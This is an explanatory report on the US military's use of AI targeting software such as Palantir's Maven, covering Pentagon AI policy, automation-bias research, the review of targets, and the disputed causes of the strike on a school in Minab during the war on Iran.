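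The five AI principles also seem to be in force, but the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, reported that nearly half of the implementation plan was unfinished (*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

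The Pentagon has changed its terms for suppliers more clearly than its written rules on weapons. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, sent commanders a new AI strategy on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Hegseth's orders of that date included a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

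Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude, and Airwars reported that the military was using the platform to assist targeting in Iran at the time. Anthropic thus drew much the same line on weapons as the directive, between software that advises a person and a weapon that acts alone. The argument over weapons did not concern the kind of work Moore had described.

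The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how the military fights. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during a battle. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. But a supplier's contract was one of the few places to put the human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive lacks. With "any lawful use" as the standard, that requirement would have to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

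Congress has not settled the matter. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards into the annual defense bill. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. It would bring together the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes, so the directive may soon apply to many more weapons. But even a much stricter version would change little about Maven's detections and rankings unless it also covered software that is not part of a weapon.

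## Whether human checks catch the machine's mistakes

A stricter directive could require people to check everything Maven produces, but it could not ensure that the checks catch mistakes. Sceptics expect many checks to fail for three reasons: people defer to machines that are usually right, speed and volume leave less time for each check, and successive reviewers often rely on the same data, so a mistake that gets past one is likely to get past the rest. If they are right, a target can receive every approval it needs without anyone properly checking it. Any one of these problems can also cause a check to fail on its own. For example, extra time does not help a careful reviewer whose map is wrong.

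### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than it deserves. It can mean accepting a wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants saw each partly hidden aircraft for ten or seven seconds. After they answered, a supposed teammate, an AI in some rounds and a human analyst in others, usually recommended an answer, and they could then change their own. The advice was right or wrong at random.

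Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. It seems that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to follow its advice, while a lot makes them less willing. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched on the AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong. Switching was often correct, so these figures show how much people relied on the advice, not how often they made mistakes.

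A later experiment measured error directly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages also count rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

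This is good evidence that soldiers don't inevitably defer to a machine. The cadets' training in AI and decision-making may be the reason, but the experiment can't confirm that because cadets differ from other students in many ways. It also took about 12 minutes, far less than a twelve-hour shift. More importantly, the AI was wrong about as often as it was right, whereas the sceptics worry about machines that are nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

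Automation bias also seems to be weaker when people are doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. When experts did a task from their own work, researchers found much weaker bias or none. An analyst looking for rocket launchers is more like those experts than like the online workers.

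People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds, and 45.1 percent of the public's, as rejections of correct AI advice. Those figures are probably too high, because the 516 cadet rounds analyzed are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice. The count therefore probably includes many rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

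Air defence crews have made both mistakes, with fatal results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can track and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles without human input. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode and trained its crews with rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and a person approved the attack.

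The Navy taught Aegis crews to put their own judgment ahead of the system's. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing 290 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Teaching people to distrust the machine is therefore not enough, because they also need to know when it is right.

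Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. On those older figures, it made mistakes often enough to remind users to check it. Yet the Army targeter whom Katrina Manson described had come to trust the software enough to click "accept, accept, accept". Either it was much more accurate on his targets, or people stop checking a tool well before it is accurate enough to justify that.

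### How much time a reviewer has

CENTCOM's 2023 goal of a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because reviewers can work in parallel. If 20 people are reviewing at any time (an assumed number, not CENTCOM's) and each target goes to one of them, that person has about 29 minutes for it.

Half an hour is enough for a reviewer to look at recent imagery and read a file, but the 20 reviewers have that long only if they all work around the clock and check each target just once.

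Much of the checking can also happen long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, which CENTCOM maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. A headquarters on that list may have had many hours of review before anyone ordered a strike. But that review may be years old, so a great deal depends on the final check, which reviewers normally make 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A fast campaign is more likely to shorten this check than any other.

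Critics often cite Israel's Lavender system as a case in which people had only seconds to approve a target. In their cadet study, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports of this were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, more time would not have fixed the problem, because reviewers could have followed the rules carefully and still approved a doubtful target.

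Software can increase or reduce the time reviewers have. If it saves a targeting cell four hours of copying data between networks, the commander decides whether the cell spends those hours looking for civilians or working on more targets.

### Several checks, one database

Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and that each check catches 90 percent of the mistakes. One check leaves five wrong targets. Four checks would leave about one wrong target in 200 such days if they were independent, meaning that a mistake one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the next reviewer to catch.

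But if the first reviewer missed the five mistakes because a database had wrong entries, three more reviewers who consult the same database may miss all five too. The command would then do four times the work and record four approvals, with almost no extra safety.

Extra checks also mean that more sound targets are wrongly rejected. If each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 950 sound targets, four independent checks will together reject about 176 of them. A commander could reasonably prefer two checks to four, as long as the second reviewer looks at something the first did not, such as this week's imagery or a public map.

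Reviewers need different evidence to guard against making the same mistake, and CENTCOM did have many sources. But a lawyer, an intelligence officer and a commander may still be reading the same file on a target, even though they bring different expertise to it.

### Maven in the war on Iran

According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Maven Smart System helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The first day's total was roughly three times that daily average.

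The opening strikes could draw on a target list that CENTCOM had built over many years, but later strikes increasingly needed new targets. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. New targets have less history behind them, so they need more review.

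Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Feldstein gave no figure, and the Pentagon has not published one.

Maven now also helps staff choose munitions. Moore said CENTCOM's 2023 recommendation engine often did worse than people at this task, and the Pentagon has released no newer comparison. A separate check on the choice of weapon is important because a family may live next door to a correctly identified target, and a bomb that is too large may kill them.

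In March 2026, Cooper gave much the same assurance as Moore, saying that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. He added that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both assurances are probably accurate about who authorises a strike, but they leave open how closely that person reviews it.

### The school in Minab

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike hit the elementary school in Minab with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

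The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, ProPublica reported. A preliminary US assessment also found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026). But the administration had not directly accepted blame by July, according to the Associated Press (2026).

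The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers say a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, and some of their claims are much better supported than others.

Almost every account gives outdated intelligence as the cause. According to Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, as summarised by EconoTimes, military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It is less clear whether the military ignored warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. The public evidence does not settle whether anyone read the note,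 so it does not show that the military knowingly disregarded it.

Over-reliance on AI is the most disputed cause. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the unreleased review listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts for failing to notice changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the targeting database.

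These accounts may be compatible. People may have left the wrong entry in the database, Maven may have carried it onto the list, and reviewers may then have accepted the recommendation. Even if Palantir is right that the software worked as designed, and retired general David Petraeus is right in believing that a person made the final decision, the human checks could still have failed.

This mistake would have been less obvious than a cloud labelled as a school bus. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer had to compare them with older images to notice the change.

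The usual procedure also relied on a person noticing an anomaly first. Reviewers could then ask for computer vision to compare images of the site in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The specialists might have supplied evidence that other reviewers lacked, so if the report is right, their absence was a failure of management rather than software.

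### Comparison with targeting by hand

People working without AI kill civilians by mistake too, and the wrong entry for the school could have misled them just as easily. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

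AI might have prevented the strike if it had been used differently. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software could compare every proposed target with public maps and recent imagery, then flag any conflict for a person to review. This check would add new evidence, unlike a fourth reviewer using the same database, and would take analysts little time unless the sources conflicted.

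A fair comparison would also count the number of strikes. If software halved the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake but tripled the number of strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half. The Pentagon has not published the figures needed for this comparison in Iran. Lewis argued that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the results afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decided. He also said that militaries don't get AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.
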